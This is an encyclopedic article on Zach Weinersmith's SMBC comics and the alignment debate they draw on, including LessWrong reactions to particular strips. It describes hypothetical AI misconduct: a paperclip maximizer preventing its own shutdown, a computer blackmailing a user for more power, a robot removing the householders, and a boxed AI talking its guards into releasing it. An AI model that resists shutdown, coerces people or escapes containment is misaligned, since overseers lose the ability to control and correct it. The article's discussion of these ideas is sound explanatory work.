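# Zach Weinersmith's comics and public views on superintelligence and AI alignment

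## The cartoonist, his strip and the ideas it draws on

Zach Weinersmith is an American cartoonist and writer who draws the daily webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC). The comic has run since 2002 and covers many subjects, including physics, religion, economics, parenting and sex. Artificial intelligence comes up regularly, with early jokes about self-improving machines and robot revolts and later ones about alignment and chatbots. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Much of the worry about alignment concerns superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Weinersmith has also discussed technology and the future directly in books and interviews, which are a better guide to his opinions than his jokes.

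### Weinersmith's career

He was born Zach Weiner in 1982. He and his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith, merged their surnames (hers was Smith) when they married. He told GeekDad (2015) that he started drawing comics in high school and posted them on a Geocities page, already under the name of a breakfast cereal. In January 2002, while in college, he launched SMBC as a three-panel strip about students. On 5 September that year he replaced it with the gag comic that still runs.

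Weinersmith earned an English degree in 2003, worked in the film industry for about two years, and then went back to college for physics, partly to have more to joke about. According to *Jokes for nerds*, a 2014 profile in the physics magazine Symmetry, he finished "almost half of a physics degree". He explains his range by saying that he reads a lot and learns slowly. He is therefore a well-read amateur in AI, as he is in economics and theology.

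By 2007 he was making a living from the comic, and by 2012 it had a quarter of a million visitors a day. It won the Web Cartoonists' Choice Award for outstanding single-panel comic in 2006 and 2007.

Three of his books are most relevant here. *Soonish* (2017), which he wrote with Kelly Weinersmith, surveys ten emerging technologies and the obstacles they face. *A City on Mars* (2023), also written with her, takes a sceptical look at plans to settle space. *Bea Wolf* (2023), illustrated by the French cartoonist Boulet, retells *Beowulf* for children with a girl as the hero.

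The Mars book did best of the three. The Royal Society gave it the Trivedi Science Book Prize in October 2024 and said the research behind it filled 27 shelves with books and papers (Royal Society, 2024). Kirkus Reviews' *Winner of the Science Book Prize Revealed* notes that it also won the 2024 Hugo Award for best related work. In a 2026 interview, Circulating Ideas' *Zach Weinersmith*, he called it "easily the best selling we've ever had" and said this was partly luck with the zeitgeist. His newest books are a children's novel, *Sawyer Lee and the Quest to Just Stay Home*, and a collection of strips about parenting, which he announced in Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal's *Kickstarter Launch!* (2026).

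The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Weinersmith, Zach*, last revised in January 2026, lists AI, computer and robot threats among the themes that "constantly recur" in the strip, along with alien invasions, gods and superheroes. In many strips a person talks to an AI, an alien or God and learns something unwelcome about humanity's place in the universe. Other strips take a whimsical premise to unreasonable extremes. Philosophers do much the same in thought experiments, which is one reason the comic and the literature on AI risk so often deal with the same subjects.

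### How a strip works

SMBC has no fixed cast or length. C-VILLE Weekly's *Cartoonist Zach Weinersmith draws humor out of science* describes it as "often one panel, sometimes more", and some strips run to ten or more panels. A wiki article titled *SMBC* lists sentient robots among the recurring characters, along with philosophically literate children and aliens from the planet Zorblax, but these are types rather than individuals. A robot that wants to kill everybody in one strip doesn't indicate how robots in other strips will behave, and there is no continuing story from which to infer a position on machines.

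Most strips have more than one ending. Readers who hold the mouse over the picture see the hovertext, an extra line that follows the main panels. *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*, a page on the fan-run SMBC Wiki, loosely dates Weinersmith's first use of hovertext to the mid-2010s. A red button below the strip reveals a bonus panel.

The SMBC Wiki traces the bonus panel to November 2006, when Weinersmith was asking readers to vote for SMBC in an online poll of webcomics and rewarded voters with a rejected idea or an early sketch. The reward soon became a drawing of what happened after that day's comic. In June 2008 he put it behind the button, so readers no longer had to vote to see it, but fans still call it the "votey".

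Regular readers treat these extras as part of the work. The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns, who reposts *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* strips about minds and machines, tells visitors to click through for the hovertext and the red-button caption. This is good advice, because the later punchlines can change the joke.

A strip of 9 October 2021 is a good example. The linguist Mark Liberman (2021) posted it on the blog Language Log in *How AI Reporting Works*. He called it "somewhat unfair, but still funny", and a commenter described it panel by panel for people who use screen readers. A man asks a computer that has scanned all of human literature to make a novel statement about life. The computer produces gibberish for eight panels, then says "People like pie" in the ninth, and the man leaps up in amazement. The last panel is a newspaper front page announcing that machine intelligence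 comprehends human desires.

So far the target is the press, and perhaps the inventor, whom the newspaper quotes as saying that his invention will change everything. In the hovertext, Weinersmith adds that he has heard "we're now down to only 4 gibberish panels". He is still taking a jab, but he also admits that the machines are improving quickly. In the bonus panel, the computer gloats that the fools have not noticed how many of its coherent phrases come verbatim from its training data, the text it learned from. This cunning plagiarist hardly fits the babbling computer of the main panels. Readers could come away with three different ideas of what Weinersmith thought of language models in 2021, depending on whether they stopped at the main panels, the hovertext or the bonus panel.

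Weinersmith sometimes makes himself the target of the bonus panel. In a June 2024 strip about whether a simple system can control a smarter one, transcribed in SMBC Wiki's *Control*, he uses the bonus panel to blame the doom of humanity on "Weinersmith's suggestion". The wiki article *SMBC* says that in later years he habitually appears in the bonus panel to disparage his own strip, almost always drawing himself naked.

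The word "I" in a hovertext needs the same caution. In the hovertext of Weinersmith's *Paradox* (2026), the speaker claims to have been "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us". This should not be read as a statement of Weinersmith's own views, because the "I" is a comic persona, drawn without trousers, who shares the cartoonist's name.

In 2015 and 2016, Weinersmith drew hundreds of bonus panels for strips from 2002 to 2008 that had none, often to make fun of how bad the old comics were. A robot joke from 2005 may therefore have a bonus panel drawn ten years later. According to the SMBC Wiki, the site has also often attached bonus panels to the wrong strips or left them out in recent years.

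### The ideas behind the jokes

The strips assume some acquaintance with a small stock of ideas, most of them older than the comic.

Superintelligence is the broadest of the ideas the strip draws on. A superintelligence would outperform grandmasters, chemists, generals and novelists at their own work, and would be better than any engineer at designing AI. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a passage that Moore and Gottlieb present to their Stanford students in *Alignment*, Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage would probably take control.

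The singularity is a predicted point at which machines that improve themselves change the world faster than people can follow. Suppose an AI takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, the successor takes six months to do the same, the next one takes three months, and so on. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, never exceeds two years, so in theory infinitely many redesigns fit into that period. Real machines would reach limits of energy, materials and time for experiments long before that, and much of the debate is about how soon.

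A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent using it tries to get the highest number possible. The choice of rule can cause problems. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much happiness from resources that maximizing the total would mean giving it everything.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the monster in a thread about an SMBC strip, *SMBC comic poorly programmed average utility maximizing AI*. One pointed out that the outcome depends greatly on whether the AI maximizes total or average happiness. In a made-up example, ten ordinary people have a happiness of 5 each and one monster has 1,000, so the total is 1,050 and the average is about 95. An AI that maximizes the average can kill the ten people and raise the average to 1,000. An AI that maximizes the total would lose 50 points by killing them,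 so it would do better to clone the monster, which brings the total to 2,050. The ten people would not have chosen either AI, although both calculate correctly.

The paperclip maximizer, a machine that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, is the best-known example of this kind of failure, and it is already close to being an SMBC strip. Somebody builds a very capable AI and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. It stops its owners from switching it off, because it would make no more paperclips if they did and might make 10^33 if they didn't. By the same reasoning it takes over the steel supply, and eventually everything else that contains useful atoms. It has no malice, but its goal gives it no reason to leave anything alone. A goal of curing headaches or proving theorems could cause the same trouble if the machine considered nothing else.

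Alignment is the work of preventing such outcomes. Suppose a household robot is ordered to keep the house clean. It works out that the people who live there cause the mess, so it removes them. The owners wanted a clean house to live in, but they only told the robot to keep it clean. The hovertext of Weinersmith's *Prompt* (2026) reads "Hope you like malicious compliance!", a phrase for obeying an order to the letter in order to spite the person who gave it. The robot also obeys to the letter, but without malice.

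The word "value" raises a further difficulty, because a machine could do precisely what its owner intends when the owner intends something terrible. Moore and Gottlieb ask whether aligning an AI will produce a moral agent, a being that can itself judge right and wrong. If it does, the engineers need some account of what right and wrong are, and philosophers have not provided one.

*SMBC* has also drawn on Roko's basilisk, an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. He argued that a powerful future AI would have reason to punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. Hearing the argument would then put a person in danger, so it was named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The forum broadly rejected the idea, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources on punishing people for what they did in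 the past. But LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, and many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the members believed the argument. The basilisk became famous as a joke about them, and the wiki article *SMBC* lists a strip on it among the comic's highlights.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

The people around LessWrong call themselves rationalists. They write about how to reason well, which for them means putting probabilities on beliefs and watching for their own biases. They were discussing the dangers of superintelligence long before most of the public had heard of the subject. Yudkowsky's interest in the theory of rational choice grew out of the question of how to give a superhuman machine safe goals.

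Effective altruism is a related movement with many of the same members. Its followers use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their donations or careers. This often leads them to fund malaria nets, and it leads some to focus on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or that its prospects are permanently ruined. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, and the figure becomes enormous if one counts people not yet born. Critics find this multiplication absurd when the probabilities are guesses.

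Both groups had reason to notice SMBC, a popular comic that joked about utility monsters and runaway machines. Its audience was far larger than theirs, and its author had evidently done some of the reading. There was also a more practical motive. A LessWrong post titled *Image*, which shared a humorous picture about AI risk by an outsider, recommended such pictures as a way to "fathom the inferential distance" between the public and the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. Inferential distance is the number of steps of argument between what listeners already believe and what a speaker wants them to accept. *Image* concluded that people already knew machines might be dangerous, but either did not take the danger seriously or thought of it as an exception, while the institute held that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default. It advised explaining what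 the risks were, since telling people again that there were risks would achieve little.

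## Singularity and robot revolt strips to 2012, and LessWrong's response

LessWrong readers were sharing SMBC's jokes about the singularity by January 2010. In *Comic about the Singularity*, dclayh linked to that day's strip, recommended its bonus panel and complained that the cartoonist had evidently not read the right essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky about life after the singularity. These were probably the Fun Theory series, which Yudkowsky had finished a year earlier. In it he argued that people would still want challenges and surprises to live for once machines had solved their practical problems, so permanent comfort would make a poor utopia.

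dclayh was holding a gag to the standard of an essay, and few readers joined in. Much of the discussion was about whether a comic deserved its own post. One commenter called the strip "quite (half unintentionally) insightful", which is praise of a sort. Other webcomics got the same treatment. A commenter in *Comic about the Singularity* remembered wincing at a singularity strip in Pictures for Sad Children. Dinosaur Comics did better: the poster of *comic the singularity in dinosaur comics* found its strip "pretty much in line with the Singularity Institute's views". Even there, a reader noted that the strip left out friendly AI, the institute's name for a machine that is reliably safe and benevolent.

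An SMBC strip of 14 August 2010 depicts runaway scientific progress without any robots. According to the machine-read transcript in SMBC Wiki's *2010-08-14*, a Dr. Demaine creates an algorithm that solves all mathematical theorems. Physics is finished soon afterwards, with the discovery that protons contain quarks, quarks contain strings, and strings contain God, who rudely tells you to go away. Engineering, chemistry and biology come next. Strictly, the premise is impossible, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But many predictions of the singularity also involve one general method solving the sciences in turn.

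In October 2010 a LessWrong user opened *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist*, a thread for logging how popular culture presented the singularity, because they thought this mattered for public relations. One reader went through SMBC by strip number. These numbers can be converted into rough dates because SMBC ran almost exactly one strip a day between number 1969, the August 2010 strip, and number 2595, which SMBC Wiki lists under *2012-04-29*.

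By this reader's account, a strip from about the end of January 2011 showed technological risks getting worse as technology advances, and another a week later showed the future as a time of increasing normality. One from October 2011 made fun of naively extending exponential trends. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty, and most real things can't keep growing that long. The reader also judged Weinersmith's work by the forum's own positions, saying that two strips "uncritically" present a standard confusion about free will and that another appears to get quantum entanglement "badly wrong".

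### The robot revolt strip

The strip that set off the longest argument about AI risk appeared around mid-January 2011. It was most likely number 2124, which *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist* describes as apparently showing "a malicious simulator". On this reading, the world is a simulation, and whoever runs it intervenes to make the singularity go badly and the disaster look like humanity's own fault.

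The LessWrong user who shared the strip presented it as another uninformed view of AI risk, and took it as another sign that people already knew there were risks. The user's post recommended using outsiders' views to gauge inferential distance. A reader objected that the strip was a parody of science fiction about rebellious machines and was not meant to show which futures were plausible. The same reader thought Weinersmith was very smart and would easily grasp the real issues.

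Another reader agreed, and thought it was silly to attribute every unrealistic story to ignorance when writers also care about plot, brevity and being funny. Yudkowsky had once suggested that an artist who drew an alien lusting after a human woman had probably never asked whether aliens would find women attractive. The reader thought this suggestion was also unkind.

The parody reading fits number 2124 better. If someone outside the world rigs the revolt, it isn't evidence about whether machines would revolt if left alone. The poster had also assumed that outsiders either didn't take the danger seriously or didn't see why it was the normal case. A commenter pointed out that a person could take the danger seriously and see why it was the normal case, yet still expect anyone capable of building an AI to understand it equally well and take care. Such a person needs a reason to doubt the developers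 rather than another explanation of the danger.

One reader's highly intelligent friend had posted the strip on Facebook as "Reason #217" why the singularity was no big deal. The reader wanted a short way to correct him without sending him to LessWrong, and somebody suggested "Webcomics aren't real".

The longer answer would have been Yudkowsky's essay on generalization from fictional evidence, his name for the mistake of treating a made-up story as if it had happened. A cartoonist picks an ending because it is funny, and would pick the same one whether or not machines will be dangerous. Reading the strip should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a dangerous singularity. The same goes for people who worry about AI because they have seen *The Terminator*. The poster's inference was a little more respectable, since you can learn from a comic which ideas its audience will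 recognise, but it is a poor guide to what the cartoonist knows.

### Whether dangerous minds are the rule

The poster's claim that most AIs would be dangerous is based on an argument about all possible minds. Human values are complex and specific, so nearly all possible minds would lack them. A powerful mind without them, such as the paperclip maximizer, would have no reason to spare us. Unless builders accurately target human values, they will therefore probably create a dangerous AI.

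A critic replied that, by this logic, software as a rule crashes or goes into an infinite loop. Most possible programs do, but most programs people use don't, because programmers don't pick them at random. Another reader added that any AI in 2050 will descend from something a human designed, and that people tend to build something of themselves into what they make. If the Vogons, the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, also built AIs, ours would probably be a bit more like us and theirs a bit more like Vogons. Someone replied that an AI for developing drugs will also differ a bit from one for predicting share prices, but that this difference doesn't make either one safe.

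The discussion then moved to how hard it is to pass on human values. The reader who had brought up the Vogons had compared values to faces, which people put on machines without thinking. A commenter answered that almost anybody can doodle a recognisable face, and many can draw a particular person's, but hardly anyone can write down human values. Yet air bags embody the wish not to die in a car crash, and planed wood embodies the wish not to get splinters. A third reader thought that cars served the values of drivers and pedestrians poorly because they were stupid, and would improve as they got smarter. On that view, cutting funding for machine intelligence would itself cause harm.

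The other side accepted the air bag example and narrowed its claim to say that designers will build in only the values they think of and those the task requires. Designers have to keep a car from exploding on the way, because otherwise it can't deliver its passengers. But the car could still terrify them and hold up an ambulance while delivering them on time, unless somebody thinks to prevent it.

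This is a better question than what proportion of possible minds are dangerous, because that proportion depends on how you choose to list the features of a mind, as one reader complained. Language models, which came later, learn from human writing and can describe human values at length. That weakens the argument from doodling but doesn't refute it, because a system can describe a value without acting on it.

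The critic also expected engineers to run an AI inside a test harness, a controlled setup that limits what a program can affect, and to fix what went wrong. In response, others cited Yudkowsky's AI box experiments, in which he played a confined AI over text chat and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out. The critic replied that the harness did not have to depend on people, and that testers could restore the AI to its original state between trials so that it never learned the results of its actions. An opponent doubted that this would be easy, because the AI would have to interact with the world enough to show whether it was friendly, and it could do damage in any of those interactions.

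Another reader noticed that the two sides agreed on more than they thought. Both wanted zero unrecoverable errors, but they disagreed about how many errors were unrecoverable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new powerful system has a 95 percent chance of being safe. The chance that twenty in a row are all safe is about 36 percent. If people can catch and repair nine failures out of ten, the chance of avoiding a permanent disaster across all twenty rises to about 90 percent. Someone could therefore agree with the critic about software and still be very worried if they thought most failures would be permanent.

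In SMBC number 2286, from about late June 2011, a machine changes people's values with their consent at each step. No test harness would flag this failure, because everyone involved agrees to it. The LessWrong thread *SMBC*, subtitled "dystopian objective function", says the comic evokes the horror of having your values changed arbitrarily. An objective function is the quantity a program tries to maximize. If each adjustment replaced 5 percent of what a person currently cared about, less than 5 percent of the original values would remain after sixty adjustments, even if the person approved every one. The person at the start would have refused the total change, but was only asked about one step at a time. *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist* calls the machine "almost-Friendly".

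People with quite different sympathies liked this sort of joke. The journal The New Atlantis has published a good deal of criticism of transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds with technology. It called two SMBC strips on the subject, one about psychological engineering and one about genetic engineering, "hilarious and brilliant".

### A Short History of Tool Use

Weinersmith's comic "A Short History of Tool Use", from around mid-December 2011, shows the route to the singularity in four steps. In the first, a human uses a wrench on a rock. In the second, a human uses a chain of linked wrenches on a tower, and in the third, on their own head. In the fourth, the chain of wrenches forms a loop. In the message behind the red button, Weinersmith places Reddit somewhere between steps two and three.

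Up to the third step, a human uses the tools, even if the human is also what the tools are working on. In the loop, wrenches work on wrenches without a human. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. Designing a better wrench doesn't make an engineer better at design, but an AI that designs a better AI has produced a better designer, which can then work on the next one.

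A loop like this can level off instead of exploding. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If r is 1, the system gains 10 points every round. If r is 1.5, ten rounds add more than 1,100 points. People who expect a sudden takeoff think r will stay above 1 for a long time, while sceptics think the easy improvements will run out, and a drawing of wrenches in a circle is compatible with both views.

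Somebody in the robot revolt discussion had quoted an argument that such a loop should take off in less than a week or more than a century. Time is measured in sequential operations, the steps a processor carries out one after another, and the claim is that a self-improving AI will take off in either fewer than 10^15 of them or more than 10^19. At two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and about 160 years. The range between them is supposed to be unlikely because it spans only four factors of ten, which is narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe. But this assumes that the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. A project that has to wait for experiments and new chips could easily take ten years, which is within the supposedly unlikely range.

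On LessWrong, one reader said that the tool strip alluded to self-improving AI without discussing it, and doubted that anyone new to the idea would know what it was about. That seems right, since none of the four steps mentions a computer and a newcomer would see only some wrenches in a ring. Some of Weinersmith's readers were insiders, though. Georgelemental, in *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal Comic*, quotes Weinersmith's note to a strip of that September, which featured a reader who worked at Google and drew loosely on a conversation at a gathering called a Beerscussion. Another LessWrong reader plainly understood the loop, commenting only "Disneyland with no children", meaning a world full of marvellous machinery with nobody left to enjoy it.

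### Felix

In 2012 SMBC ran a strip about an AI and a man named Felix, which is Latin for "happy". According to readers in *SMBC comic*, the AI maximizes total happiness, and Felix's happiness compounds. The AI therefore makes humanity build pyramids for him in chain gangs and forbids suicide.

Felix is a utility monster. Robert Nozick invented this being as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A note to Existential Comics' *In which Peter Singer investigates a basement flood* gives the example of a monster that gets 1,000 times as much from a piece of cake as a human does, but the multiple can be much smaller.

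Suppose Ann and Ben are sharing six slices, and each gains 10 units of happiness from a first slice, 6 from a second, 2 from a third and nothing after that. Three slices each is best, giving 36 units in total, while four for Ann and two for Ben gives 34. Utilitarianism supports equal shares here because the next slice does most good to whoever has least, and this is normally a point in its favour. Now suppose a monster joins them that gains 12 units from every slice, however many it has already eaten.

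| Division of six slices | Ann | Ben | Monster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 16 | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| One each for Ann and Ben, four for the monster | 10 | 10 | 48 | 68 |
| All six for the monster | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The monster enjoys a slice only slightly more than a hungry person does, but it takes everything because its appetite never dulls. Existential Comics' *A Dialogue on Freedom* notes that most people recoil from this as unfair.

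The strip's case is worse than the cake example. Ann and Ben only go without, whereas the AI makes people suffer for Felix's benefit and won't let them leave. Felix's enjoyment also grows faster than his share, which undermines the earlier suggestion that an AI maximizing total happiness would clone the monster. If a being with n units of resources has a happiness of n², one Felix with 100 units has 10,000, while two with 50 each have only 5,000 between them. A commenter made the same point, saying that when happiness compounds, giving everything to a single monster produces more of it.

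A reader called Thomas used Felix against one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Yudkowsky had asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He judged the specks worse, because with that many people the tiny irritations add up to more than any torture. The number is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, each three the exponent of the one below. Thomas argued that anyone who accepts this reasoning must also accept the pyramids, since Felix's happiness is great enough to outweigh the suffering of billions of slaves.

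Other readers said the cases differed. A majority vote would torture the one person and depose Felix, while a rule that puts the worst-off person first would depose Felix but spare the person from torture. These differences are real, but they help only people who don't decide by adding up happiness. Anyone who does, and who puts no limit on how happy Felix can get, has to accept Thomas's conclusion.

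So several readers proposed other ways to add up happiness across people. One suggested a ceiling, with each person's happiness running from 0 to 100 percent. Another suggested rescaling so that each person's worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, but admitted that this gives too little weight to other gains for people who are terrified of spiders. For example, suppose two people each gain 10 units from a cake. If one person's range is 100 units and fear of spiders widens the other's from 100 to 200, the cake counts as 0.10 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

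A commenter in *Humans are utility monsters*, a separate LessWrong discussion, went further and asked why the size of the monster's pleasure should matter to anyone else. Another replied that most people value their family's happiness above that of countless strangers. That explains why someone might sacrifice a great deal for another person, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so for Felix.

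Someone also proposed giving the slaves a drug that made them happy on Felix's behalf, just as a patient is given an anaesthetic for an operation that is going to happen anyway. An opponent objected that the AI would then be rewriting people's values, much as in the strip about consent, and would no longer need Felix, because it could make everyone just as happy that the laws of physics keep working.

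Thomas also asked whether the pleasure of tourists could ever justify the pain of the people who built the real pyramids. In *SMBC comic*, a reader called Rhwawn estimated about 935 tourists per worker, assuming 2,150 years of tourism at an average of 3 million visitors a year and 50,000 workers for each of Egypt's 138 pyramids. Somebody else assumed exponential growth in tourism and got about a billion visitors, or roughly 145 per worker. Two readers pointed out that archaeologists now think the workers were mostly paid, and Thomas then switched his example to the Aztecs.

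## Strips on alignment, chatbots and machine rule, 2013 to 2026

"Brains vs. Supercomputers" begins with a boast about the human brain and ends with a computer blackmailing a woman. SMBC Wiki numbers the strip 3678, which SMBC reached in about March or April 2015, so its appearance on the syndication site GoComics on 20 March 2016 was almost certainly a rerun.

In one strip, a character has read that the brain is faster than a supercomputer. Another asks what it is faster at, and asks the first to multiply two seven-digit numbers. The first can't, but points out that a person can look at a picture and tell you if it's pretty. The other then asks why a day of supercomputer time costs more than a year of a poor person's time. The suggested answer is that maybe the computer is just better at negotiating. In another strip, a computer tells a woman called Sally that it has her browser history,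 and she promises to get it more power.

A price doesn't measure ability, so the question about prices is less decisive than it sounds. A poor person's time is cheap largely because few people are bidding for it, while a supercomputer has high running costs and a queue of users. "Better at negotiating" is therefore a decent answer, and blackmail is an extreme form of negotiation. We never learn what the computer wants the power for, but it hardly matters, since more power helps with almost any goal, as it does for the paperclip maximizer. The bonus panel contains only the words "Soon" and "The world."

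### Doubts about minds

A strip from October 2015 makes fun of the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he passes back the symbols the rules prescribe. They believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded from this that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Critics often reply that the man is only one part of the room and that the room as a whole understands.

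*SMBC: Chinese room*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, complained that the Chinese room thought experiment only confirms whatever intuition you start with, and praised Weinersmith for showing how ridiculous the set-up is. A real room would be the size of a warehouse, and the man inside might take years to answer a question. Doing a modern chatbot's calculations by hand would take even longer. A language model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. A man who did one a second without sleeping would need about 6,300 years for each word or piece.

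A reader thought Weinersmith had overdone it by having the room tackle questions such as whether P equals NP, a famous problem in computer science, when most Chinese speakers would just say "Huh?" The blogger agreed that this weakened the satire a bit. The room's slowness makes Searle's example less persuasive, though it doesn't refute his argument, which was about what is possible in principle. People who picture a man with a book feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but they have no such clear feeling about a warehouse that operates for thousands of years.

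In a strip from late May 2016, robots discuss whether humans really feel emotions or only pretend to, according to readers of Language Log's *Do humans actually understand speech?* (2016). One reader objected that the clinching argument shows only that humans feel emotions in some cases, not that they never do. Another couldn't see why anybody would design a robot to have emotions for their own sake, and said that satire aimed at straw men is less effective. A third replied that the bad reasoning was the joke, with stupid robots standing in for stupid people. That seems the better reading, because the robots see human behaviour from outside and explain it away, just as people do with machines.

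The same reversal opens a strip from April 2020, in which a character asks whether humans are capable of thought. The partial transcript in SMBC Wiki's *Thought* then mentions a computer that can give you the best route to Tokyo. A year earlier, the hovertext of a strip in Liberman's *Self-aware autoreply* (2019) suggested that automatic email replies might be constantly becoming self-aware and then, in revulsion, switching off their own higher mental functions. Nobody could rule this out by reading the emails, because a program that became self-aware and immediately shut down its mind would send the same replies as one that never became self-aware.

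Weinersmith has also adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his version, which SMBC Wiki partly transcribes, judges try to tell people who read a whole book from people who read only a paragraph. The book passes if the judges are right more than two-thirds of the time, and fails if they do no better than chance. If they are right less than one-third of the time, it goes on the reading list for a class on philosophical modernism. A score that low means that people who read the book seem to know less about it than people who didn't. The passing condition is the reverse of the one in Turing's test, which a machine passes when the judges can't tell the difference.

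### Align

According to the hovertext of the strip "Align", people need only "create new bigotries faster than they can learn to live in harmony". "They" are presumably AIs. The speaker may want the AIs to stay as hateful as the people they are supposed to resemble, or to be too busy hating each other to unite against humanity.

This raises the question of whether an AI should match what people do or what they think is right. An AI that copies what people do has plenty of records to learn from, but it can exaggerate their biases. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 80 of 100 applicants from the north of a city and 40 of 100 from the south, although all 200 were equally likely to repay. The bank trains a system to predict the officers' decisions using only where each applicant lives, and the system scores a point for each match. It does best by approving every northerner and rejecting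 every southerner, which scores 80 + 60 = 140. Approving everybody would score only 80 + 40 = 120. The officers' approval rates for the two groups differed by 40 percentage points, and the system that matches their decisions most often widens that gap to 100.

If the bank's official policy is to treat equal applicants equally, the system could follow that instead. But ideals conflict, and some are terrible. A machine that followed the ideals of a slaveholding society would have defended slavery. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 answer was that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody knows how to calculate that, and people who start with different values might still disagree however much they learned.

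An AI also can't just ignore what people do and rely on what they say. Suppose a smoker says she wants to quit but buys a packet every day. She may enjoy smoking and say she wants to quit to please her family, or she may hate it and be addicted. Both explanations fit her purchases, so an AI could watch her buy cigarettes for years without learning whether it should hide them from her.

Chatbot developers combine the two approaches. They first train a model to predict human writing, including bigoted writing, and then adjust it to give answers that human raters approve of. The second stage brings the model closer to people's ideals, although raters also tend to approve of flattery.

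The LessWrong user who shared "Align" included the hovertext and linked to Weinersmith's Patreon page. The user suggested that people might want to follow him because comics about AI and robots come up now and then. This was a friendlier reception than in 2010, when dclayh complained that Weinersmith hadn't read the right essays.

### Laws and orders

Another strip adds a law to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Comments in *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal Creator Zach Weinersmith*, a discussion on the forum Lemmy, suggest that the new law tells robots not to be dicks.

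In Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. A reader asked how such a robot would handle the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. Pulling the lever would injure someone and doing nothing would allow five people to come to harm, so the First Law forbids both.

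One reader who knew the stories answered that the robot would choose the smaller harm and probably damage its own brain by doing so. Another thought it must pull the lever whichever way the lever was set, because then it would at least have acted. But the law forbids injuring people as well as standing by. The First Law sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and doesn't rank the forbidden ones. A utility function can rank them by scoring one death at −1 and five at −5, but then the robot is adding up welfare across people, as the AI that served Felix did.

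A reader also noticed that Asimov's robots would stop executions, since the First Law outranks any order to stand aside. Someone replied that this was intended, so that nobody could use them as killbots. The fourth law is much vaguer than the other three, and a robot would need considerable social judgement to obey it, which may be why it is appealing. A robot that understood what it means to be a dick would probably also know to avoid the malicious compliance in the hovertext of Weinersmith's August 2026 strip "Prompt".

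One commenter on Liberman's 2021 post about AI reporting traced the dream of servants that need no precise orders to the *Odyssey*. In the poem, the Phaeacians' ships have no rudders because they already know where people want to go.

### Chatbots

In the SMBC strip in Language Log's *AI Cyrano* (2018), computer-generated text fails to impress a woman. The post said she had good reason to be unimpressed, because the program was a Markov chain, a method that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. The title refers to Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man.

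A Markov chain chooses each word based only on the previous word or few words. If "I" is followed by "love" three times in ten in its training text, the program writes "love" after "I" three times in ten. Each pair of words sounds natural, but the sentence wanders because the program doesn't take earlier words into account. Language Log recommended LSTMs instead, a type of neural network that retains some information from earlier in the sentence. A reader pointed out that most Twitter bots still used Markov chains because easy-to-use tools existed for building them.

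In July 2024, Language Log's *Another meme collision* reprinted a strip whose hovertext reads "Wishing I had just taken this job instead of joking about it", and referred readers to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the singularity. Commenters argued about whether AI could replace preachers. One reader had ChatGPT write sermons against fornication, including one restricted to the King James Bible and another in Latin. Another commenter asked how many of the roughly 500,000 clergy in the United States could write better than ChatGPT, and a sceptic estimated 499,988. He said he would report such a sermon to the bishop, and called the Latin one a bland five-paragraph school essay.

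Weinersmith also mocks people who sell AI. In one strip, a man in a suit tells an audience that AI will replace apps with a single terminal where you can find anything you want. A heckler shouts that this used to be called the internet. The man cries "Seize him!" and robots and drones chase the heckler away. In the bonus panel, Weinersmith shouts at the stage to bring back Memepool, an early website that collected odd links.

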